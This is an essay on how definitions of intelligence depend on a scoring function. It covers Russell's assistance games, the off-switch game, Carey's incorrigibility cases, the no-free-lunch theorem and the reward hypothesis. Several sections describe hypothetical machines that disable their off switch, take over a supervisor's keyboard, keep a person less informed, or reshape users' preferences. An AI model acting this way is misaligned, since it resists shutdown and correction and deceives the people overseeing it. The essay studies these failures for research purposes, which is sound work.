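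Human error matters for an uncertain robot too. Let $e$ be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whatever the stakes. She then gets 18 with probability $1 - e$. With probability $e$ she blocks every good plan and allows every bad one, which averages −8. Waiting is worth

$$18(1 - e) - 8e = 18 - 26e$$

and it stops being the best option when $e$ reaches about 0.31. Refusing to hand over control can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

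Assuming a fixed error rate underrates adults, who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In a common model, the human allows a plan worth $U$ with probability $1/(1 + \exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If $\beta$ is 10, she allows a plan worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −30 only about 5% of the time. She is wrong in about 14% of all cases, yet waiting is still worth about 16.5. If the same proportion of errors fell at random, waiting would be worth 14.4.

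Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine becomes less useful if designers make it as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the human got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing a plan, and the loss grew with the number of plans it could choose from.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add learning to the original game. The human tells the robot which options she prefers, and the robot uses her choices to estimate her utility function before it decides whether to act, wait or do nothing. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and sometimes chooses at random between two that taste much the same. They again find that the robot must be uncertain about her utility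 if it is to leave its off switch alone.

### Whose objective it is

The four questions have different answers here than they do for perfect rationality. The criterion is how well the outcome matches human preferences. The people the machine serves supply the scoring function, though they never have to write it down. In the basic assistance game, that function is fixed and only the machine's information about it changes. The definition doesn't require the machine to represent an objective, but the first principle and the assistance game do.

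Russell's criterion therefore specifies whose objective counts but leaves that objective unknown. Under this criterion, nobody can defend the sorter that drops every letter into bin 3 by inventing a utility function that fits its behavior, because the sorter is useless unless the people who rely on it want their letters there.

### Whether the objective is still fixed

A sceptic might object that this is still the standard model. The robot maximizes a reward function that never changes, and the only difference is that it doesn't know one of the function's parameters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that they want the robot to have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". They also prove that any assistance game of this kind reduces to a single-agent decision problem in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the world. An agent that solves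 this problem maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way.

Russell also concedes that if no evidence can ever reduce the machine's uncertainty about an objective, the machine can behave exactly as if it were certain. It can replace all the possible objectives with their average. In the office-supplies example, suppose the robot can infer from the human's behaviour only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1/3, and she then leaves it to work alone. Its best policy is to act as if $\theta$ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. Likewise, a robot that can't reach anyone to ask about its plan should carry it out, just like a robot that is certain the plan is worth 10.

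Uncertainty alone therefore does not make a machine cautious or deferential. It changes the machine's behaviour only if the machine can still learn something before it has to act. Russell accepts this, and says the main difference between the two models is the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it runs.

The objection is correct about the mathematics, but the difference is real. Legg and Hutter's agents also learn what earns reward, but they maximize the reward signal itself. In an assistance game, the machine treats what people do as evidence about what they want. A reward-seeking sorter can gain by taking over its supervisor's keyboard, but a sorter playing an assistance game gains nothing that way, because numbers it typed itself are not evidence of the supervisor's preferences. Russell's complaint about fixed objectives is best understood as applying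 to objectives that designers treat as completely known.

### When the machine has finished learning

If the machine defers only because it has more to learn, it will presumably stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

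The off-switch example shows how the problem arises. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 15.4. If the robot could first watch her closely enough to learn $U$ exactly, it could act on good plans, drop bad ones and achieve the full 18 without letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

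Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that this does no harm if the robot has learned correctly, because it will cancel the plans that the human would have stopped. The danger is a robot that has finished learning and is wrong. The blog post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If every objective it considers possible includes paperclips, people's protests may change its belief about the colour but can't persuade it to stop making paperclips.

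In the off-switch game, suppose the robot has concluded that $U$ lies between 5 and 15, when $U$ is really −30. The human reaches for the switch. The robot assigns zero probability to negative values, so it can only interpret her action as a mistake. It disables the switch and carries out the plan, and she loses 30.

This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, but an uncertain machine can still recover from a bad first guess if it gives some probability to every objective people might have and interprets their behaviour roughly correctly. Those conditions are hard to meet. Benavoli and colleagues point out that comparisons between recipes reveal only the order in which a person ranks them, so many utility functions fit her choices equally well. Choices between gambles would reveal more about how strongly she prefers one recipe to another, but a machine can't always arrange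 for people to make such choices.

### Errors in the machine's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs games in which a programmer has made a small mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which and recommends an action.

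Nine robots in ten have the correct formula. In the tenth, somebody typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. She can't get more than 2 from any other game, so her overall average is negative however she plays.

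An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as Russell's second principle requires, and has the right probabilities for it. But every value of $\theta$ leads it to the same wrong action, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ would change what it does.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- If engineers force the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
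- This protection fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work.
- If designers offer a large reward for shutting down, sound robots shut down as well and nobody gets any benefit.
- If they offer exactly what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, it no longer minds, but the slightest advantage in avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when other parts of the system contain errors. Adopting it would lose some of the appeal of the off-switch game, in which the robot accepts shutdown without dedicated code.

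Carey chose the numbers to make the games come out badly, so the games can't show how common such failures would be. Still, an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong. People least need the switch when the robot's model of the human is sound, and that is the case in which the off-switch theorem guarantees that the robot will defer.

### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has found. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

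| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best policy, then, the assistant sometimes runs code without asking the person, even though she is perfectly rational and its only goal is her payoff.

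Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, she at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the best assistant always asks. When she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, one of its best policies is to always defer to her. But a channel that carries only part of this information can make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel.

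By Russell's criterion, an assistant that bypasses the person in these cases is more beneficial, because her payoff is higher. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may not capture all her preferences, such as a preference for being asked. Their results also give some reason to worry about deception. If she decides without considering why the assistant asked, extra information can leave her worse off, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

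*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that, in an adapted version of this game, a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it or shut it down. It defines the off switch as working if a machine that waits and receives the order to stop ends up off. Designers who reward a machine separately for keeping its switch working would be prescribing part of the objective themselves. This departs from Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it may be sensible if the machine's estimate of those preferences is unreliable.

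### Larger assistance games

Solving an assistance game exactly is hard even with a correct model. The basic game is much easier than cooperative games in general because the human's preferences are the only private information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it may still be very challenging. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier research typically used small two-dimensional grids with about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

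*AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters. No assistant could store a probability for each one, so it needs a more compact way to estimate what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* also assumes, for simplicity, that the human's behaviour depends only on her goal and the present state of the world. At least one optimal human policy has this form, but real people also act on what they remember. For example, someone whose assistant has misunderstood her will probably explain herself differently the next time.

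*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn as they interact repeatedly. It presents efficient algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the total reward that the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An actual assistant is therefore constrained by limited computation, the problem that led Russell to bounded optimality.

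### Preferences as the target

Russell lists several problems with using human preferences as a target. One is that people's actions don't always reveal what they want. When someone loses at chess by making a bad move, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. A machine has to know how people make mistakes before it can infer their preferences. But it can't tell from the move alone whether the player wanted to win and played poorly or wanted to lose and played well.

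Requests also need interpretation. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who asks for a cup of coffee and presumably believes there is a café nearby. If the nearest is hundreds of miles away, the machine should check with the person before setting off. People also act on plans they made earlier. A man writing the introduction to an essay has not recently compared writing with every other use of his afternoon, so his behaviour is weak evidence that he prefers it to all of them.

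Some preferences may not fit the framework. An assistance game gives each person a numerical reward function, which can't represent a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Benavoli and colleagues therefore extend their off-switch game to people who have several utility functions at once. If a plan is better by one function and worse by another, even perfect knowledge of both doesn't determine whether the machine should go ahead.

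The problem becomes harder when a machine affects several people whose preferences conflict. In 80,000 Hours' summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers giving everyone a machine that serves only its owner, but this would favour people who care little about others. Laws could forbid antisocial behaviour, but a very capable machine would probably find loopholes. A machine that counted everyone's welfare equally might leave its owner to help people in much greater need, and few customers would buy one.

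Counting everyone's preferences equally also requires a common scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't provide. Somebody has to choose how to compare one person's utilities with another's, and decide whether to count malicious preferences or a wish to be richer than the neighbours. "Satisfy human preferences" is therefore an incomplete objective for a machine that serves more than one person, and its designers must supply the rest.

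Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. In the basic assistance game, $\theta$ never changes, so the theorems don't settle this question. Russell also worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as propaganda already does. 80,000 Hours mentions reports that YouTube's recommendation algorithm pushed users towards extreme political views because this kept them watching.

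Suppose a listener likes jazz, and the best playlist a machine can make for her is worth 6 by her current preferences. Over a few months, it could get her to prefer pop, then give her a playlist worth 9 by her new preferences but only 2 by her old ones. If designers score the machine by the preferences she ends up with, it has a reason to change them. Scoring it by her current preferences removes that reason, which is a good first reply to Russell's worry.

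The reply can go further, because people's present preferences can include preferences about how they change. A smoker may want to stop enjoying cigarettes, and someone who takes a music course may hope to come out with different tastes. A machine that served these wishes would help with some changes and avoid causing others. This works reasonably well for adults who have thought about how they want to change. It works much less well for young children, who, as Russell notes, lack the rich preferences of adults and seem to acquire many of theirs from the people around them. A machine that served only a four-year-old's present preferences would keep supplying sweets and cartoons. Parents who refuse to do this rely on a view of which changes would be good for the child, which they can't get from her present preferences alone.

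## Whether any criterion can do without an objective

The six criteria look very different, but the same four questions apply to each of them.

| Criterion | What it scores | Who supplies the scoring function | Is it fixed while the machine runs? | Must the machine pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | How often interrogators take the machine for the person | Turing wrote the rule, and each interrogator judges by unwritten standards | The rule is fixed, but interrogators' standards drift over the years | No, though influencing the interrogator is the easiest way to pass |
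| Perfect rationality | Whole histories of what happens | Whoever applies the criterion | Yes | No |
| Bounded optimality | The histories a program produces on a given machine, including its delays | The designer | Yes | No |
| Universal intelligence | Reward across all computable environments | Legg and Hutter's formula, completed by whoever picks the reference machine | Yes, within each environment | No, but it must respond to reward to score highly |
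| Skill-acquisition efficiency | How far a learner gets beyond what it knew and was shown | The tester, who picks tasks, thresholds and weights | Yes, within each task | No, though ARC-AGI-3 requires it for the length of a game |
| Beneficial machines | How well outcomes match human preferences | The people the machine serves | Yes in the basic assistance game, but real preferences change | Not by the definition, but Russell's first principle requires it |

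All six definitions need a scoring function, but they differ in who supplies it and when. Turing wrote his rule in 1950, a designer specifies the score before choosing a program, and the people a beneficial machine serves may never write down their preferences. No definition in the table strictly requires the machine to pursue its objective, though Russell's advice to designers does.

Six examples don't prove that a seventh definition would also need a scoring function. But there is a mathematical reason to expect any ranking of machines to depend on the weight given to each objective.

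### The no-free-lunch theorem

A tester cannot avoid choosing weights by trying the machines on every possible search problem and counting all problems equally, because the machines will always tie. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

In a search problem, a function $f$ gives each point in a finite set a value from another finite set. The search algorithm doesn't know $f$. It picks a point, sees the value, uses what it has seen to pick another, and never picks the same point twice. A performance measure $c$ turns the list of values it has seen into a score, such as the highest value so far. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem says that for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$, any score $k$, any number of picks $m$ and any measure $c$,

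$$\sum_{f} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,a))\big) = \sum_{f} \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

The sum covers every possible function. $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that $a$ gets from its first $m$ picks, and $\delta$ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly $k$. Since the counts are equal for every $k$, the average scores are equal too.

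With two points, A and B, and values of 0 or 1, there are only four functions.

| Function | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f_4$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the goal is to find a 1 on the first pick, an algorithm averages 0.5 wherever it starts. Adding a third point, C, lets the algorithm see its first value before choosing where to look next, but that value doesn't help it choose, because every combination of the remaining values is still possible and counts equally. For example, if it finds a 1 at A, four of the eight possible functions remain. B has the value 1 in two of them, and so does C.

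Unequal weights break the tie. In the two-point example, suppose $f_3$ has a weight of 0.4 and the other functions 0.2 each. Starting at A averages 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, while starting at B averages 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If $f_2$ gets the extra weight instead, B is the better start. The algorithm's objective is to maximize whichever function it is given, so these are weights on objectives.

The theorem also limits Bennett's unweighted comparison of systems, in which one system outranks another only if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Over the full set of functions, any two search algorithms reach a given score on the same number of functions, so neither can outrank the other.

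The theorem is about searching a function that stays the same, so it doesn't directly cover a robot whose actions change what it encounters next. But a similar argument works for rewards. Suppose a tester considers every way of assigning a reward of 0 or 1 to each possible history of observations and actions, and counts them all equally. Half of these assignments give a reward of 1 to any given history, so every machine averages 0.5 per step across them.

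### Real problems are not evenly distributed

Wolpert and Macready's theorem assumes finite sets, which they point out is always true on a digital computer. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. The theorem also does not count the time an algorithm takes to choose each point, so an algorithm that needs a year per point ties with one that needs a second. A tester who deducts points for delay can rank the two even if every function counts equally, but the size of the deduction is then part of the scoring function.

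Equal averages can also hide differences that matter to some people. Wolpert and Macready note that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a little on many. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large shortfalls would prefer the first algorithm, and that preference is another choice about how to score.

The usual objection is that nobody faces all possible problems equally often. Wolpert and Macready agree, and Igel and Toussaint show that the tie holds if and only if functions that contain the same values in a different order are equally likely. In the two-point example, this only requires $f_2$ and $f_3$ to have the same probability. If $f_1$ has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the distribution is far from even, but both starting points still average 0.2.

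Igel and Toussaint also show that a distribution chosen at random has zero probability of meeting this condition. Ordinary assumptions also violate it, such as the assumption that neighbouring points never differ in value by the largest possible amount. So in practice, some algorithms are better than others.

But as Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, knowing only that real problems are unevenly distributed gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another. If we average over all possible distributions, all algorithms again perform equally well. To justify an algorithm that climbs towards higher values, we need a more specific claim, such as that high values tend to lie near other high values. Anyone who uses the objection to support a particular algorithm has therefore supplied a weighting of problems.

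Some researchers have tried to escape the theorem by appealing to simplicity. Wolpert replies that they have assumed a distribution that favours problems with short descriptions, and which descriptions are short depends on the reference machine.

A defender could say that these weights are facts about the world and have nothing to do with what anyone wants. This is partly right. If $p(f)$ is how often a problem comes up, $w(f)$ is how much it matters and $s(f)$ is how well a machine does on it, the machine's overall score is

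$$\sum_f p(f)\, w(f)\, s(f)$$

We can learn $p$ by observation. A post office can count how many blood samples and how many catalogues it handles, but it has to decide for itself how many lost catalogues are as bad as one lost blood sample. Even $p$ depends on whose problems we count. Wolpert's own example is the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. He says years of work have presumably produced algorithms suited to the versions "of interest to TSP researchers".

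A ranking isn't arbitrary just because it depends on a weighting. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One uses whichever method did best on data held back for testing, and the other uses whichever did worst. They predict new cases equally well when averaged over all possible functions. Nobody would follow the second scientist's example, even though Wolpert points out that nobody has precisely stated the assumption that justifies the first's. Every contest that uses hidden test data relies on this same assumption about the world, which is substantive but not controversial.

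### General over what?

The theorem also appears in arguments about artificial general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, question whether even humans are truly general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they use the theorem against definitions that claim true generality.

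Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar claim by LeCun. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he accepts that the theorem constrains any finite system but says LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This is a good reply, because a machine could be general across the problems people meet without doing well on every possible function. But somebody then has to specify which problems "general" covers.

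Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this point a theorem by proving that whether an agent counts as AGI can depend on the distribution of tasks. Majumdar takes an agent that scores higher on one task than on another and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The agent then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. The proof is simple because the result amounts to little more than the fact that an average depends on its weights.

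A definition could avoid averages by requiring a pass on every task. Majumdar rejects this because a single badly chosen extra task could then change the verdict. Such a definition would still need a list of tasks and a pass mark for each.

### Intelligence as prediction

Prediction seems to offer a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, because a forecast of rain is right or wrong whether or not anybody wants rain. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares defining intelligence as prediction with definitions based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation and learning efficiency. He judges them by four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a scientific definition should stay close to the everyday concept, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six, partly because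 predictions are fairly easy to check.

Even prediction needs a rule for scoring errors. Suppose a river floods on 5 days out of 100. One forecaster never predicts a flood and is wrong 5 times. Another predicts a flood on 15 days, including all 5 real floods, and is wrong 10 times. The first forecaster makes fewer errors, but if a missed flood counts as much as 20 false alarms, the first gets 100 penalty points and the second gets 10.

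Asking for probabilities removes some of this difficulty, because standard scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. But these rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose it rains four days running. One forecaster gave rain a 50% chance each day, while another gave it 100% on three days and 5% on the fourth. Under a rule that adds up squared errors, the second forecaster does slightly better, with a penalty of 0.90 against 1.00. Under a rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first does better, with a penalty of 2.77 against 3.00.

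The tester must also decide which events the machine should predict. Critics of the theory that brains work to minimize surprise ask why, in that case, anyone would leave a dark room where nothing happens. A machine that can choose where to go could get a perfect prediction score by staying in such a room. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does something similar with its delusion box.

Even a machine that predicted well in the real world wouldn't need an objective. A printed tide table predicts high water but has no objective. Chen considers this a weakness of the prediction-based definition. It rates two people who forecast rain equally well as equally intelligent, even if only one of them takes an umbrella. It would also count weather-forecasting systems as intelligent.

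Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction". To benefit, an agent has to think of possible actions and assign values to the states they lead to. This is an open objective because the agent supplies the values itself, so a parent who accepts a worse life for the sake of a child can still be acting intelligently. It is also a pursued objective, because Chen says an intelligent agent must be motivated to gain the benefits it predicts. None of the six criteria in the table requires this motivation of a machine. Chen started with the definition that seemed least related to goals, then added a goal to explain why anyone would act on a prediction.

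His change creates a measurement problem, because a tester must know what a machine values to find out whether it has benefited. Chen criticizes definitions based on internal reward because a person's internal rewards are hard to measure, but his own definition has the same difficulty.

### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang's definition, adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, doesn't mention a goal. Monett and Lewis, whom Chen cites, surveyed experts and found that 56% agreed with this definition, more than with any of the other eight.

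Adaptation needs a standard because a change can be an improvement in one respect and a loss in another. For living things, Chen takes the standard to be an advantage in survival or reproduction. For a face-recognition system trained in Japan, he asks whether it also works on faces in the Netherlands or Kenya. These are different scoring functions and can give conflicting results. A face-recognition program that makes its users so dependent on it that nobody dares to switch it off has adapted very well by the standard of survival, even if it recognizes faces badly.

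Measuring intelligence by survival is a human choice, even if survival seems like a neutral standard because nature determines what survives. The choice has odd results, and critics of the adaptation view point out that it would seem to count bacteria as intelligent. Chen adds tardigrades, tiny animals that can withstand freezing and high pressure, and viruses that infect several species.

Wang has a partial answer, because he cares more about effort than outcome. As Chen describes his view, an intelligent system makes the fullest use of the knowledge and resources it has, but may still fail. This probably excludes the tardigrade, whose toughness isn't an effort to solve anything. But because an effort has to be an effort to do something, it also places the objective in the system itself, rather than in whatever standard an outsider uses to judge the outcome. Wang's definition doesn't specify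 what the system is trying to do, but it comes closer than any of the six criteria to requiring that the system try.

In Legg and Hutter's collection, Hideyuki Nakashima goes further and denies that the standard exists in advance. Nakashima defines intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment, where the system acquires its criteria for "properly" along the way. People often learn a craft this way, including what counts as good work. But if only the system's own criteria matter, a mail sorter that drops every letter into bin 3 could pass by acquiring the criterion that letters belong in bin 3. To rule it out, an observer needs a second standard for judging the acquired criteria.

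### Open-ended production of novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) posed the most direct challenge by removing the objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The ordinary version of their algorithm favoured robots that finished closer to the exit. It often failed in a harder maze with dead ends near the exit, because robots that entered the dead ends scored well and those that started on the longer, correct route scored badly. The other version, which they called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere earlier robots hadn't. In that maze, novelty search found a way to the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness succeeded in 3.

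This is good evidence that scoring a machine by its distance from a goal can be a poor way to reach the goal. But the algorithm still scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of other robots. Lehman and Stanley chose to reward new final positions. If they had rewarded new numbers of left turns instead, the algorithm would have collected robots that turned left an unusual number of times, and there would be little reason to expect many of them to reach the exit. They also removed the exit only from the search, and still used it to decide which method had worked better.

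The robots didn't need to pursue novelty. The algorithm compared them from outside and kept the unusual ones.

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness more generally, in terms of a system that produces a sequence of items, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict what comes next. The sequence is novel if an observer who stopped learning at any point would find later items increasingly hard to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence makes later items easier to predict. An open-ended system must produce a sequence that is both. Television static doesn't qualify, because watching more of it doesn't help the observer predict the next frame.

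Whether a system is open-ended depends on an observer, who supplies the scoring function. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for an engineering student, who can learn from each design and still be surprised by later ones, but not for a mouse, which can't learn anything from the designs. The observer's way of measuring prediction errors also determines which differences between designs count. The system doesn't have to represent the observer, try to surprise anyone, or make anything useful. For example, a series of ever more ingenious poisons could be open-ended for a chemist.

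### When an objective is smuggled in

Saying that a definition smuggles in an objective implies that the objective is hidden. This is unfair to Turing, who announced his scoring rule, to Russell, who says openly that human preferences are what count, and to the psychologist Howard Gardner. Gardner's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection concerns solving problems or making products that are "valued within one or more cultural settings", so he says where the values come from, though he doesn't list them.

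Other definitions, namely perfect rationality, bounded optimality, Wang's and Chen's, openly leave the objective to be specified, but people can forget to specify it. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so calling a machine rational conveys almost nothing unless we say which function it maximizes. Roger Schank's definition, "getting better over time", has the same gap, because it doesn't specify what the machine gets better at.

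The accusation is more accurate when a choice of tests or weights settles the objective without anyone saying so. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which leaves the decision to whoever writes the questions. Legg and Hutter's formula explicitly gives simpler environments more weight, but it doesn't show that the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Calling one forecaster more intelligent than another requires choosing which errors matter, and calling a system creative, which differences count as new. These choices are usually reasonable, but people may make them without noticing.

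A single word can also hide the fact that a definition leaves its objective unspecified. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a system that can learn to outdo humans at "anything important that we can do". To apply this standard, someone must first decide what is important. A hospital and an advertising agency would probably draw up very different lists, and a machine that met the standard for one might fail it for the other.

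## Whether defining intelligence as optimization shaped what was built

As part of his criticism of the standard model, Russell claims that AI researchers defined intelligence as achieving objectives and then set out to build machines that fit the definition. Researchers did adopt this definition and build many machines that optimize something, but both could be true even if the definition had no effect on what they built.

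Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that defining intelligence as optimization shaped what was built: that the definition came before the practice, that some people chose a project because of the definition or learned a method through it, and that engineers who didn't hold the definition built something different. The third matters most, because if people who had never heard of rational agents built the same kind of machine, something else probably led both groups to it.

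### The textbook and what came before it

Russell says that rationality "won out" but does not explain how. His 2017 interview gives more detail. The textbooks of the time treated language, search and game playing as separate fields, and he wanted one that presented them all as rational decision-making under different assumptions. Finding a route on a map, for example, is rational choice for an agent that can see everything relevant, has no rivals and knows exactly what each action will do.

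If actions have uncertain results, the same problem becomes a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. Operations researchers already studied these processes, but Russell says that most AI researchers had never heard of them and that few people taught reinforcement learning. He and Norvig put both in the book, along with utility theory from economics. The definition could plausibly have influenced the field this way, because students learned to look for the objective in every problem and to use the tools for optimizing it.

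Russell calls the book "unreasonably successful", but he co-wrote it. Even a very popular textbook might have changed little if its readers would have learned the same methods elsewhere.

The order of events also weakens the case that defining intelligence as optimization shaped what was built. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s and became a better player than Samuel. Reinforcement learning emerged around 1988, the year Judea Pearl published his book on Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and the textbook came out several years after that.

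Russell's account of expert systems suggests that what was built also partly shaped the definition of intelligence. Programmers built these systems by interviewing specialists and chaining together the rules they collected. Long chains could count the same evidence more than once and produce far too much confidence in a conclusion, so companies found large systems hard to correct and maintain. Bayesian networks avoided much of this. They also needed estimates of how often a disease causes a symptom, which medical experts found easy to give. Researchers therefore had practical reasons to switch to probability, and its success probably made a definition based on expected utility more attractive.

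### The reward hypothesis

The clearest evidence that this definition shaped what was built comes from reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time, an idea known as the reward hypothesis.

Whether this is true depends on what the reward may depend on. Suppose a machine stamps two letters, and its owner wants the stamps to match but doesn't care whether they are blue or green. Let $b_1$ and $g_1$ be the rewards for stamping the first letter blue or green, and $b_2$ and $g_2$ the rewards for the second. Then

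$$(b_1 + b_2) + (g_1 + g_2) = (b_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + b_2)$$

The left side adds up the two matching results and the right side the two mixed ones. Since the totals are equal, the matching results can't both score higher than both mixed ones, whatever numbers the owner picks. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that many tasks have this problem when the reward depends only on the present state and action. The owner can solve it here by including the previous colour in the state and giving a reward of 1 for a match. Bowling, Martin and colleagues show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that the hypothesis holds for preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further condition about time.

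*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes much further, proposing that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language, social skills and the other abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximizes food, for instance, has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them. The paper doesn't prove that a machine could learn all this in a reasonable time.

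David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals at Go, and Sutton co-wrote the 2021 paper. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They point to AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. So at least one influential group of researchers stated the definition and built systems that followed from it.

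However, the essay can't have started the recent return to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained this way to reason, seven months earlier.

### Other fields and language models

Control theorists, statisticians and economists also optimize a given objective, as Russell himself points out, and they didn't get the idea from AI. In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which fits a line to data by minimizing the total squared error.

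A common cause would explain this better than AI's definition of intelligence does. Anyone who compares designs by a number can try to improve the number, and mathematicians have developed powerful methods for doing so. AI researchers with a different definition would probably have used these methods too. The definition may still have affected how soon they adopted them, since Russell wrote his textbook partly to connect AI with these other fields.

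Language models are harder to fit into Russell's history. Claude Shannon was measuring how well people could predict the next letter of an English text by 1951, as part of his theory of communication, and engineers later used statistical models of word sequences to recognize speech. A modern language model begins its training with a similar task. For a text of $N$ words $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce

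$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

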